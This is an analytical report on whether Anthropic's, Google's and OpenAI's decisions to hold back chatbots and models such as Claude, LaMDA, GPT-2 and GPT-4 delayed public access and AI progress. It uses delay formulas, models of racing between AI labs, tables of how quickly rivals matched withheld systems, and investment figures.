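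Without the rumour, the launch could have slipped. OpenAI had already shelved the chatbot once, and few people inside the company were enthusiastic about it. "None of us were that enamored by it", Brockman said in an interview quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*. OpenAI also used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and would have had to find such data elsewhere if ChatGPT had launched later. On balance, the rumour probably brought the first capable chatbot forward by about two to four months.

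### What the holdback gained and lost

The effect of Anthropic's decision depends on the comparison. Suppose Anthropic could have released Claude publicly in early July 2022, and Claude would have been the first capable chatbot.

| Course of events | First capable chatbot | Delay compared with releasing Claude in July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude | July 2022 | None |
| Anthropic holds Claude back and OpenAI hears about it, as happened | 30 November 2022 | Five months |
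| Anthropic holds Claude back and OpenAI hears nothing | End of January to end of March 2023 | Seven to nine months |

If Claude would not have been ready until September, the actual delay shrinks to three months, and the delay without the leak to between five and seven. In both cases, Anthropic's restraint let another company launch first, and the public waited longer than it would have if Anthropic had launched. But OpenAI launched sooner than it had intended because it thought Anthropic was about to. The leak removed roughly a third to a half of the delay that might have occurred if Claude had stayed secret.

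This is why Amodei can say that the world gained a few months while Reuters suggests that the AI boom might not have spread so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Amodei is comparing what happened with a world in which Anthropic released Claude, while Reuters is comparing it with one in which OpenAI had no rival to fear. If Anthropic had never trained Claude, there would have been no rumour, and ChatGPT would probably have arrived in early 2023. Anthropic therefore seems to have brought the first capable chatbot forward by building Claude, though by less than releasing it would have.

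The table is also based on the assumption that people would have noticed Claude. Anthropic was little known in the summer of 2022, and Meta's BlenderBot had flopped. Even OpenAI underestimated ChatGPT. In a poll on the company's internal messaging system, most staff guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), described a betting pool on first-week users in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. A public Claude might have spread just as quickly, or it might have gone largely unnoticed outside the industry.

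OpenAI would have noticed a public release of Claude, though. It hurried when it had heard only a rumour and expected a modest audience, so it would presumably have hurried at least as much if Claude had been open to everyone. If Anthropic had released Claude in July, OpenAI might have released ChatGPT in August. That somewhat strengthens the case for a real delay, because the race between the two companies would have started earlier even if the public had ignored Claude.

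None of the accounts establishes how the rumour reached OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had worked there, and a chatbot that friends and family can use is hard to keep secret. OpenAI evidently learned that Claude existed but not that Anthropic meant to keep it private. A rival that knows only this can't tell whether a company is holding back or preparing to launch, and it is commercially safer to assume a launch is coming.

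If chatbots had taken off in early 2023 instead, the first capable one most people used would probably have been GPT-4, which was far better than the model behind ChatGPT. Investors and competitors would have had less time to react but a more impressive chatbot to react to, so a three-month delay in its arrival would not necessarily have delayed the boom by three months.

### OpenAI's own holdback of GPT-4

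While OpenAI was rushing out ChatGPT, it was holding back GPT-4, partly for the same reason Anthropic gave for holding back Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, describes "acceleration risk", the risk that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. This was one reason OpenAI gave for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4. It also consulted forecasters about how a longer wait would affect the risk.

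OpenAI spent a good part of the seven months between August 2022 and March 2023 on work that any careful developer would have had to do. It began recruiting outside specialists in August, and more than 50 eventually helped look for dangers. The early version they tested would, for instance, help people find websites selling illegal goods or plan attacks. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests. It reported that the released version behaved much more safely in most cases but that its safeguards were still brittle. OpenAI did not say how much of the wait was due to this work and how much to the fear of a race. GPT-4 came out in the month that OpenAI officials had reportedly considered before ChatGPT existed, so there is no obvious sign that the company delayed the release further once a race was under way.

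OpenAI's staff did not find it strange to delay GPT-4 to avoid a race and hurry out ChatGPT to avoid losing one, because they thought ChatGPT was a small step. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that they had not considered it a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want, pointed out that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT was not much more capable than its predecessors by standard tests, but it was easier to use. A company that judged the risk of a race by a model's raw ability would naturally worry about GPT-4 and not about ChatGPT.

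That turned out to be a mistake, since the weaker model set off the rush. OpenAI had launched it so quietly that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice, according to the passage Willison quotes. A few months later, OpenAI wrote that it had learned from "recent deployments" that launching quietly can do only so much to avoid acceleration, especially when a system makes new abilities easily accessible. OpenAI did not name ChatGPT, but no other launch of that period fits the description so well.

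Holding back GPT-4 could achieve much less after ChatGPT's success. Until ChatGPT launched on 30 November, keeping GPT-4 private helped keep investors and the public from seeing how good chatbots had become. After the launch, they had seen a fairly good one, and Google was already hurrying to respond. OpenAI had already started a race, though it could still avoid making it worse.

When Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, unveiled its Bing chatbot in early 2023, many people assumed that it was running on GPT-4. OpenAI would tell Heaven only that Microsoft was using "one of our next-generation models", customised for search. If the assumption was right, some of the public was using a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had announced the model.

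## A simple model of how much one developer's delay can achieve

When a lab holds back a chatbot, the length of the public's wait depends on when someone else would have released one. A simple model gives the length of that wait from the release dates, and a second formula estimates how much a late chatbot delays later AI progress.

### The earliest release sets the date

Two numbers describe each developer. T is the date on which it could first release a capable chatbot, and h is how long it then chooses to wait. It releases at T + h, so capable chatbots reach the public on the earliest of these dates:

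arrival date = the smallest T + h among all developers

Suppose one developer has a chatbot ready before any rival releases one, and holds it back for h months. This delays the arrival of chatbots by h months or by the time until a rival releases one, whichever is shorter. If a rival was going to release first anyway, holding back causes no delay.

Suppose Claude was ready for public release in late August 2022, near the end of the range of dates people have given. Anthropic released it on 14 March 2023, nearly seven months later. If OpenAI had launched its first chatbot alongside GPT-4 in mid-March, as its officials had considered, Anthropic's wait would have delayed the arrival of such a chatbot by that full period. But OpenAI launched on 30 November, so the delay was only a little over three months.

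Google's delay plausibly started in either September 2021, when it could have released LaMDA if it had rushed after announcing it, or May 2022, when Lemoine said it considered a launch. The end date could also be September 2022, when Character.AI released what was, on a generous definition, the first capable chatbot. The table gives the delay in each case, assuming that the other cautious company kept waiting too.

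| Who held back, and when it could have released | Character.AI counts as first, September 2022 | ChatGPT counts as first, 30 November 2022 | OpenAI waits until mid-March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, late September 2021 | About 12 months | 14 months | 17 to 18 months |
| Google, mid-May 2022 | 4 months | 6 to 7 months | 10 months |
| Anthropic, late August 2022 | A few weeks at most | A little over 3 months | Nearly 7 months |

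If Character.AI came first, Anthropic's restraint hardly mattered. Google's restraint still mattered, but it had helped create the competitor that ended the delay.

Google's delay lasted 14 months and Anthropic's lasted three, but the combined delay is 14 months rather than 17 because Anthropic's three months were also the last three of Google's. During those three months, either company could have given the public a chatbot, and the public went without one only because both waited.

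Starting from a world in which everyone releases as soon as they can produces the opposite error. If only Google had held back, the public would have waited 11 more months for a chatbot, until late August 2022, when Claude would have come out. Anthropic holding back alone would have caused no delay, because the public would already have had LaMDA. Those figures add up to 11 months, yet the two companies together would have caused a delay of 14. One company's restraint causes more delay when others also hold back, because the wait ends as soon as any developer with a working system releases it.

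### How close the next developer is likely to be

A developer deciding whether to wait does not know when its rivals will release. Suppose each rival is equally likely to release at any time in the next two years, independently of the others. With one rival, the average wait for the next release is 12 months. With three rivals it is six months, and with five rivals it is four months. In general, the average wait is two years divided by one more than the number of rivals. So if many developers were close behind, a single holdback probably achieved little.

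Research on simultaneous invention gives some reason to expect that other developers will build what one developer holds back. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. On that view, the Transformer, large amounts of text and enough computing power made it certain that some company would build a capable chatbot, but not which one.

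The sociologist Robert Merton accepted much of this but saw a gap in the evidence. A list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out the people who worked on the same problem and failed. Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If only a few are trying and some of them stop, the discovery may be far from inevitable, at least for a while.

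Later counts suggest that when a researcher drops an idea, usually nobody else is about to publish it. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these counts, including one by Hill and Stein, who found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the protein structures in a large database. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, and the rate for patents is far lower. If a researcher dropped an idea and others had a steady 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody had published it after 20 years. But simultaneous discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be important.

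Few people in 2022 knew that chatbots would be big, but at least five companies had built one by that September. The companies were hardly independent, but shared knowledge makes developers more likely to be ready at similar times. The low rates that Clancy reports are more relevant to a developer that abandons a line of research early. If OpenAI had given up on large language models in 2019, when by Brin's account Google was underinvesting in them, it might have taken a long time for somebody else to build GPT-3. By the summer of 2022 several companies had already done the research, so holding back could only postpone its release.

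Merton also noticed that scientists sometimes ignore a published discovery until someone else makes it again. Similarly, the public largely ignored Meta's BlenderBot 3, which came out a few months before ChatGPT. The first-arrival formula counts every release of a capable chatbot as a success. If a public Claude had only an even chance of catching on, Anthropic's three months would mean an expected delay of about six weeks to the first popular chatbot.

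### From a late chatbot to late progress

A delay in chatbots delays frontier progress only if their arrival speeds it up. Let g₀ be the rate of progress before the boom and g₁ the faster rate afterwards. If the boom starts d months late, progress runs at g₀ instead of g₁ for d months and falls behind by d × (g₁ − g₀). After that it runs at g₁ in either case. Making up the lost ground at that speed takes

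delay to later milestones = d × (g₁ − g₀) / g₁ = d × (1 − g₀/g₁)

If the boom makes progress one and a half times as fast, g₀/g₁ is two thirds, and postponing the boom by three months delays later milestones by one month. If the boom doubles the rate, the delay is a month and a half. If it adds only 10%, the delay is about eight days. The delay is always shorter than the postponement, because some progress happens without the boom. At one and a half times the old rate, Google's 14 months would delay later milestones by nearly five months, and the seven months by which Anthropic might have postponed the boom would delay them by a little over two. Systems that developers had trained before the boom, such as GPT-4, are not delayed.

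The formula also assumes that the boom is equally strong whenever it starts and that it never ends. Suppose instead that investors have a fixed amount of money to spend and the boom lasts three years. Postponing the boom then delays the milestones reached during it, but by the time it ends the world has caught up, and later milestones arrive on time. If the boom has to end on a fixed date, perhaps because electricity runs short, postponing its start makes it shorter. The lost progress then has to be made up at the old, slower rate, and a three-month postponement delays later milestones by a month and a half.

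Later changes in the rate of progress also affect the length of the delay. Suppose the boom has delayed progress by a month, and progress then doubles in speed for an unrelated reason, such as cheaper chips. The delay shrinks to half a month, because the missing progress now takes half as long to make. But if progress doubles in speed because AI systems have become good enough to help build their successors, the doubling itself comes a month late, and the delay remains a full month.

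### Rivals who respond

So far the model has treated each rival's T and h as fixed, but the record of ChatGPT's launch suggests that they can change. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until mid-March, the rumour about Claude cut its h by three and a half months. Merton described the same behaviour among scientists, who hide their early work for fear that someone will beat them to a result, then publish too soon in order to claim it.

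A rival could also respond to restraint by waiting longer. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that if Anthropic publicly stopped improving its models for three months and let outsiders verify this, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to do the same. One developer's restraint could then delay progress by more than the original gap between developers. One commenter thought such a pause was very unlikely to lead to a worldwide one.

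In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when a rival would want to follow a company that stops. In their model, two companies develop a technology at the same speed, and either can permanently stop at any time. Going further raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that wipes out both companies. Once the risk is high enough relative to the extra profit, each company would rather stop as long as the other stops too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

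When companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing can go on forever, because a company that stops may be left behind for a long time before its rival reacts. Learning sooner mostly helps, but it also means that a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If each company suspects that the other might never stop under any circumstances, a moderate improvement in transparency can make an early stop less likely.

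Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude met neither condition for a rival to do the same. OpenAI apparently knew about Claude but not about the decision, and its staff saw little new risk in a chatbot. Even if Anthropic had announced its decision, OpenAI would probably have seen no reason to follow.

### Slowing down against a rival that keeps going

Slowing development raises a similar problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible.

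In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research, which advances at half the developers' maximum speed. The leader slows to the pace of safety research, while the rival continues at full speed and catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both remain safe. If it keeps racing, the leader has gained a short safe period but lost its lead, and its expected profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. As in the first-arrival formula, the time gained is the time the rival needs to close the gap.

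The risk from racing determines whether mutual restraint or mutual racing can last. Let s be the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum, a the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Mutual restraint becomes sustainable once the risk reaches (1 − s)(a − b), and mutual racing stops being sustainable once the risk exceeds (1 − s)a. Between these values either can last, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Above the higher value, a company does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the added safety is worth more than the progress it gives up.

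In this model, profit-seeking companies race if they believe the risk is low. Most people at the companies involved in 2022 did not think a chatbot could wipe out their industry, so the model gives little reason to expect that other companies would have copied one company's restraint. It would give more reason to expect this if developers came to believe their next systems were dangerous.

### Training during a holdback

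Companies can keep a system from the public and go on improving it, as Google did with LaMDA. Holding a system back this way does not directly slow frontier progress, but it makes the next release a bigger step. Suppose a developer improves its model steadily and normally releases a version every three months. If it skips three releases, the next one gives the public a year's progress at once. People who wanted more time to adapt wait longer, but then have to adjust to a larger change.

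A more impressive chatbot may also set off a larger boom. Suppose that releasing a weaker chatbot would have raised the pace of progress to 1.5 times its previous rate, but releasing a better one three months later raised it to 1.6 times. The faster pace would make up the lost ground about 15 months after the later boom began, and every milestone after that would arrive earlier than without the holdback. These numbers are invented, but a boom that started with GPT-4 could have been stronger for this reason.

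Unreleased work also makes it harder for companies to trust each other's restraint. Suppose two companies are both moving at half speed, and one secretly switches to full speed. If a trained model takes six months to reach the public, the faster company will have a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range of risk, restraint can survive a short lag between training and release but breaks down if the lag is too long. They suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. Holding a model back lengthens it, even when the motive is caution.

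### Less safety when the race is close

The formulas measure only time, but holding back a chatbot can also change how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity", also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing, with 1 meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

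If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 gives 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the 80% to 60%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar factor in its model of two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In that model, a country has less reason to hurry if it could live with a "safe loss", where the rival wins and no catastrophe follows.

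Adding competitors usually increases the danger. If capability varies over the same range as safety, enmity is 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Making every team's capability public can also increase the danger. With two teams, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

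This counts against waiting, because a leader that lets its rivals catch up loses the lead that allowed it to be careful. The argument applies more strongly to a developer that stops training than to one that only delays a release, since a developer that keeps training can stay ahead technically. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with a single winner, but several companies went on selling chatbots after ChatGPT. Still, OpenAI's two-week rush to launch ChatGPT fits the model's prediction about close races.

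The company that waited may cut corners as well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers ran rival companies. Over at least five rounds, they could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most steps by the end won. Falling behind led to unsafe development. Consistent with this, Google lowered its standard for release once ChatGPT was ahead.

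## How quickly rivals matched systems that were withheld or released first

One developer's restraint delays a technology only until another developer releases it, so it matters how far behind the next developer usually is. ChatGPT's launch is a poor measure of this lag because Google and Anthropic had already built their own chatbots. Earlier and later AI systems give better measurements. In the table, each follower lag starts when the first developer announced or released its system. "Weights" are a model's trained parameters, which people need to run it on their own computers.

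| System | What the developer withheld | First comparable systems | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI), February 2019 | Weights of the larger versions; training data | Connor Leahy's copy, June 2019, unreleased | 4 months |
| | | OpenGPT-2, August 2019, downloadable | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | Weights | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020, unreleased | 7 months |
| | | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022, weights on request | 23 months |
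| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), April 2022 | Weights; at first, open access | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI), August 2022, downloadable | 4 months |
| Imagen and Parti (Google), May and June 2022 | Everything except the papers | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 2 to 3 months |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), November 2022 | Weights | Claude and Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Weights; most technical details | Gemini Ultra (Google) and Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), early 2024 | 11 to 12 months |
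| | | First Chinese model to pass it, May 2024 | 14 months |
| Best closed models, January to May 2026 | Weights | Best downloadable models | 4 to 6 months |

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a paper about it, but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI then released the others in order of size so that it could study the risks of each before releasing the next. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*

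By June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had built his own version of the full GPT-2 model. Leahy wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had never used a Transformer before. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, and Google lent him the specialised chips for a training run of about a week. He published samples of the model's writing but no test scores, so it is unclear how good the copy was.

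Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. The AI company Hugging Face also held back its large GPT-2 model, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar system called Grover. In August OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model.

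Other developers largely copied OpenAI's restraint for six months, but OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's when it heard about Claude three years later. In 2019, OpenAI had announced what it was withholding and why, and many of the developers who followed its example were students and academics with little money at stake.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University undercut OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 by releasing a model of the same size. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience in language modelling. The students adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most collections of text, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's. *OpenGPT-2* argued that so many people could copy GPT-2 that withholding it offered little protection, and that large models were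 the best tool for countering machine-written text.

OpenAI kept to its schedule and released the full model in November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it wanted to complete a test of staged release. Its nine-month wait had therefore delayed public access to a full-size GPT-2 by about six months, and the delay would have been less than five if Leahy had gone ahead in July. OpenAI's university partners used the wait to study how people might misuse the model. But Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could not work for long once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

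OpenAI also withheld the text it had used to train GPT-2, so the Brown students built a public substitute from web pages that Reddit users had shared. In 2023, long after GPT-2 was obsolete, people were still downloading the substitute close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### GPT-3 and the cost of catching up

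GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so far fewer people could afford to copy it. The most detailed account of how the technology spread is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier. He spent roughly 500 hours on it, compiled case studies of nine models and consulted about 30 experts. He classed a model as similar to GPT-3 if it predicted text in the same way and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, and as a replica if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original.

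OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Within seven months, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, but it did not publish a paper about it for another year. Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3, 23 months after its publication. It let researchers download the weights of its model, OPT-175B, if it approved their request.

Money explains much of the difference between seven months and 23 months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta needed about $6 million and a core team of 11 people instead of 25, because chips had improved and other developers had published useful methods and software. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 earlier but failed. Motive also mattered, since most developers that could afford such a model built a variation on GPT-3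 rather than a copy.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concludes that they lacked only insight into how useful such a model would be and how predictably language models improve as they get bigger, which they gained from GPT-3. Other secrets mattered much less to a rich company. The lack of free software for training large models delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. Publishing a model's exact training settings saves a follower about 8% of the computing cost.

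Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its results, another developer would have taken six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the regularities in scaling that led to it. His 90% confidence range is one to 18 months. He says many of his conclusions come from argument and intuition rather than hard evidence, so the range deserves as much attention as the six-month estimate.

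Cottier also identifies two papers that were held back. He estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. If no other developer was within four months of the same discovery, OpenAI's wait delayed its rivals by the full four months. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed this delay, though it was about as long as Anthropic's later delay of the arrival of chatbots.

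### Image generators in 2022

Companies also held back systems that generate images from text, which provides a second test of whether holding back delays a technology or only changes who supplies it. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but at first admitted only people from a waiting list. Google published papers on two comparable systems, Imagen in May and Parti in June, but released neither system. In August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download.

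The public therefore waited at most four months longer than if OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 to everyone on the day it announced the system. The actual delay was shorter, because OpenAI would have needed time to prepare for that many users and was letting more people in over the summer. Google could have cut the wait to about a month by releasing Imagen in May. As with LaMDA and Claude, the wait lasted this long because more than one company was cautious.

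Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. That is very little time to start, train and release an image generator, so Stability AI was almost certainly working on one before it could have learned much from DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion would probably have come out at about the same time even if OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 entirely secret.

Restraint did affect what kind of image generator people got. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, where it could refuse requests and ban users. People who download a model can remove its safeguards. Stability AI had planned a slightly more cautious release, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, Solaiman reports. In September OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2.

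Caution at OpenAI and Google therefore delayed public image generation by a few months and let a company with much less control over its users supply it. Their caution may also have led to chatbots being released sooner. Forbes listed the excitement over Stable Diffusion among the reasons OpenAI returned to the chatbot it had shelved, and people might have been less excited if they had been using DALL-E 2 freely since the spring.

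### Matching GPT-4

GPT-4 is a better test than ChatGPT of how quickly rivals could build a comparable model, since no other company is known to have had one when GPT-4 came out. Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were probably the first to match it, in early 2024.

Chinese developers took slightly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score for each model. No Chinese model beat GPT-4's score until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 was released. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before the release, so its technical lead was longer than 14 months, perhaps by as much as half a year.

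Rivals took longer to match GPT-4 than DeepMind took to surpass GPT-3. One reason may be that OpenAI published very little about how it built GPT-4. Another may be that GPT-4 was more expensive to train, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took nearly 70 times as many calculations as GPT-3's. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because no developer has published full details of how it built a model as expensive as GPT-4 while that model was still the best in the world.

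In May 2023 a Google researcher wrote in a leaked internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." The researcher predicted that developers of freely available models would eventually overtake both companies. Quartz (2025) wrote that the memo had come to look prophetic, since rivals kept matching breakthroughs within months. The researcher was right that followers would keep reaching where the leaders had recently been, but three years after the memo, freely available models had still not overtaken the leaders.

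### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Most leading American companies now keep their models' weights private, while most leading Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones therefore largely means comparing China with the United States.

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI (2026). For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the best closed model. A model counts as matching if its score is not clearly worse, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average gap is six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged three months since the start of 2023.

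In another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This average is longer than the open-weight gap partly because the comparison has a stricter test for catching up, and probably also because Meta and other Western companies released some of the best open-weight models in the early years.

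The choice of tests matters even more. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. It scored 97% on one set of competition math problems, close to the 100% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software engineering test that CAISI had not made public, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. As an American agency, CAISI might prefer to find an American lead, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

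The same disagreement arose over Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot AI released in July. It beat the leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found it well below the latest leading models in computer security. In August the British institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in that field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that puts the gap at six to seven months.

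The most recent estimate of the gap is one of the shortest. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, citing American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

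Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months, roughly the time DeepMind took to surpass GPT-3. The estimates probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. An outsider measuring the gap in autumn 2022 would also have understated it, because GPT-4 already existed but few people knew.

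### From a follower's lag to a delay

Followers usually learn from the leader, so they catch up sooner after a release than they would have if the leader had kept its work completely secret. DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3 when it could read the paper and knew that such a large model was worth the expense, and it would presumably have taken longer without that knowledge. Developers today can also train on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. If Ahmed is right that a crackdown on distillation would widen the gap, followers catch up quickly partly because they have access to the leaders' models.

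Complete secrecy is hard, though. Two of LaMDA's creators left Google and built a chatbot elsewhere, a rumour about Claude reached OpenAI within months, and Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in less than two weeks. A developer that tries to keep a system secret will probably delay rivals longer than the lags in the table suggest, but not as long as complete secrecy would.

Gaps between public releases can also make rivals look further behind than they are. DeepMind finished a rival to GPT-3 in December 2020 but kept it quiet, so someone who followed only public releases in 2021 would have thought it had none. Leahy could have released a full-size GPT-2 almost two months before the Brown students did. In both cases, part of the public lag came from the follower's choice to hold back, which could have changed at any time.

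OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 by the time Anthropic had a chatbot to withhold. A lab had more to gain from withholding its work in 2020, when Google and DeepMind had the means to build something like GPT-3 but did not yet see how valuable it would be. If Cottier is right, OpenAI could have delayed them about half a year by publishing nothing. This would not have slowed OpenAI, which already had the best model and could have trained a better one.

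## Whether AI progress sped up after ChatGPT

Delaying a chatbot delays later AI systems only if the boom after its release speeds up progress. Investors put far more money into AI after ChatGPT's release, but the computing power developers used to train their largest models kept growing at about the same rate as before. Scores on tests of AI ability did not start rising faster until 2024, and by then developers had also found a new way to train models.

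### Comparing before and after

Researchers usually estimate an effect like this by extending the trend from the years before an event and measuring how far the actual figures depart from it. The estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued without the event and nothing else affected the figures at about the same time.

It isn't safe to assume that the earlier trend in AI would have continued without ChatGPT, or that nothing else changed at the same time. Growth that depends on ever larger budgets can stall unless new investors arrive, so even if the trend stayed the same after ChatGPT, the boom that followed could have sustained it. Other things also changed soon after, including the chips available. Nvidia had announced the H100, a much faster AI chip, in March 2022, and buyers were installing it in large numbers in 2023.

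The boom also took time to affect AI progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so one planned in early 2023 might not have trained a model until 2025, though developers could put new chips into existing buildings sooner. Looking only at 2023 could therefore miss most of the boom's effect, but extending the comparison to 2026 means separating that effect from everything else that happened in between.

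### Money and new developers

Investment changed first. Private investment in generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other material) reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so the increase was not part of a general rise in AI investment. The total for generative AI rose modestly to $33.9 billion in 2024. In 2025 it jumped to $170.9 billion, about half of all private AI investment, according to the newsletter AI to ROI.

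The 2023 jump is the clearest sign of a ChatGPT effect in these statistics. The 2025 jump is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, which was more than two years old by then. Single deals can also distort the totals, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes investment as heavily concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals.

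These totals leave out what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, and that spending reacted more slowly. According to their annual reports, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $106 billion on property and equipment in 2021, $119 billion in 2022, $113 billion in 2023 and $180 billion in 2024. Microsoft's years end in June, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses, which it was building more slowly in 2023. The big increase came in the 2024 figures, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

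The companies' chip purchases changed sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Some of the 2023 surge was due to the H100, which would have been on sale anyway. But the surge also depended on demand, and ChatGPT had given customers a reason to buy the chips.

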